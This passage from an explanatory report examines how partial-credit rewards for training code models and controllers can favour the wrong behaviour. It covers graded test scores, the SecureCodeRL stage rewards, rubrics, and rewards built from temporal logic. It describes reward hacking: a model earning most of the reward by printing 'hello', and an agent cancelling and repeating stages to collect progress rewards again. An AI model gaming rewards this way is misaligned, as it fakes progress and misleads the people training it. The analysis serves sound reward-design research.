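The graded reward was fine-grained enough to learn from, since nearly half the scores in the useful groups lay between 0 and 1, but these scores often favoured the wrong solutions.

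In one problem, a program has to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, and give only the remainder after division by 12,345. One solution multiplied the whole grid into an enormous number, then divided it by the number at each position. It passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time on the larger grids, and no small repair can fix that. Another solution used the right method but scored lower because of a fixable bug. The graded reward therefore made the first approach more likely and the second less likely.

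To find out how common this is, Li, Liu and colleagues examined 392 problems for which none of the 16 solutions was fully correct. They had another language model compare each failed solution with a correct one and decide whether it was repairable, meaning close to correct, or took an unproductive approach. In 318 problems, the 16 solutions included both kinds. In 116 of those, the best unproductive solution scored higher than the best repairable one. In 225 of the 392 problems, the reward encouraged at least one unproductive solution while discouraging a repairable one.

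A language model made these judgements, so the exact numbers are uncertain. In a second test that didn't rely on those judgements, the researchers made one small training update from each group and measured whether a known correct solution had become more likely. Its probability barely changed, because some of the failed solutions raised it and others lowered it.

The experiment shows that a score can rise without the work getting any closer to completion. It covers only small models that write a single program, and training methods that give each solution one overall reward, so it doesn't show that partial credit is useless for an agent that works through a long job in many steps.

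*Beyond Binary* (2026) identifies a related bias in simple partial-success rewards and proposes weighting the tests to correct it. For example, if nine tests out of ten use easy inputs, a program can score 0.9 by handling only those. Weighting the difficult test more heavily would lower that score. Li, Liu and colleagues tried weighting tests by difficulty and found no improvement, but they sorted them into only three levels, so a finer method might do better.

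### Credit before anything works

Some rewards start much earlier than the first passed test. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), many failures came from programs that crashed or printed nothing, so the reward pays for getting past these stages:

| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Can't be read as valid code | 0 |
| Is valid code but crashes | 0.2 |
| Runs but prints nothing | 0.4 |
| Prints anything at all | 0.6 |
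| Passes k tests out of T | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

A program that prints "hello" and stops therefore earns 60% of the maximum reward on any problem. Suppose a model can choose between this program and a serious attempt that passes every test with probability p and crashes otherwise. The serious attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.8p, so it is the better choice only if p is above one half. On a hard problem with a 30% chance of success, the serious attempt has an expected reward of 0.44, compared with 0.60 for "hello". Under a pass/fail reward, the serious attempt would be the better choice whenever it had any chance of success.

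This calculation only shows which behaviour earns more reward on average, and a model may never learn the trick. A designer could reduce the danger by making the early stages worth much less. If printing something earned 0.06 and crashing 0.02, a serious attempt would earn more on average whenever its chance of success was above about 4%. The reward would still discourage crashes.

### Rubrics as rewards

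Many tasks have no tests to run. The quality of an answer to a medical question, for instance, depends on several things that somebody has to judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trains models with a list of weighted criteria for each question, and the reward combines the weighted judgements. A pass/fail reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as whether the answer matches the known solution.

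As with the weighted flood alarm, a model that fails an essential criterion, such as telling a patient to call an ambulance, can make up the lost reward by doing well on minor ones. A designer can prevent this by giving no reward unless the model meets the essential criterion.

Rubrics can also correct a pass/fail reward that checks only the answer, which gives full marks to a model that reaches the right answer to a mathematical problem by faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which a rubric penalises the faulty steps. It also reports that one team got better results by combining pass/fail rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions than by using either alone. This supports using each where it fits, but it isn't a comparison of the two on the same tasks.

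### Rewards from temporal logic

Researchers who train robots and other controllers sometimes write the objective in temporal logic, the notation KAOS uses for goals. They can turn a formula such as "an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes of the report" into a reward in at least three ways.

The most direct method is to give a reward of 1 if the whole run satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is then the probability of satisfying the formula, so an agent that maximises it also maximises the goal's satisfaction rate. But a pass/fail reward is hard to learn from when successes are rare.

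Another way is to reward progress. Software can convert a formula for a task with several stages into a chart of those stages, and the agent earns a reward each time it reaches a new stage. For the ambulance, the stages might be allocation, mobilisation and arrival, worth a third each. An agent that always mobilises an ambulance but never gets it to the patient would then earn two-thirds of the maximum. If the agent can earn the reward for the same stage twice, it could get even more by cancelling and repeating the allocation.

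An agent can be rewarded for progress without gaining anything overall from unfinished work. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards don't change which behaviour is best if they equal the change in some measure of progress. That measure has to return to zero at the end of the run. The agent then receives a third for allocation and a third for mobilisation, and loses both if time runs out. If the ambulance arrives, the agent receives the full reward of 1 for the goal and also loses the two-thirds. The total is 0 for failure and 1 for success, as under pass/fail, but the agent receives feedback along the way. This helps only if the training method uses the reward from each step. The methods in the programming comparison use one total per solution, so the extra rewards would make no difference to them.

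Signal temporal logic is a third way, and it resembles a quality variable. It applies to measured quantities and scores each run by its margin, often called robustness, which is the distance from the border between success and failure. With a limit of 14 minutes, an ambulance that arrives after 10 minutes has a margin of +4, and one that arrives after 15 has a margin of −1. The margin for several conditions is the lowest of their margins if all must hold, and the highest if any one is enough. A near miss therefore scores better than a 40-minute wait, so an agent can learn from failures alone.

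Taking the lowest margin as the score prevents an agent from making up for a failed condition by doing well on another, which an average would allow. The agent also has no direct reason to improve any condition except the worst one. If the conditions use different units, such as minutes and metres, a designer has to put them on a common scale, and the choice of scale works like weights.

The sign of a single run's margin always shows whether that run met the goal, but maximising the average margin over many runs can lower the satisfaction rate. Of the two ambulance services compared earlier, the one that averages 11 minutes has an average margin of +3. The steadier one averages 12 minutes and has an average margin of only +2, but it is late less often.
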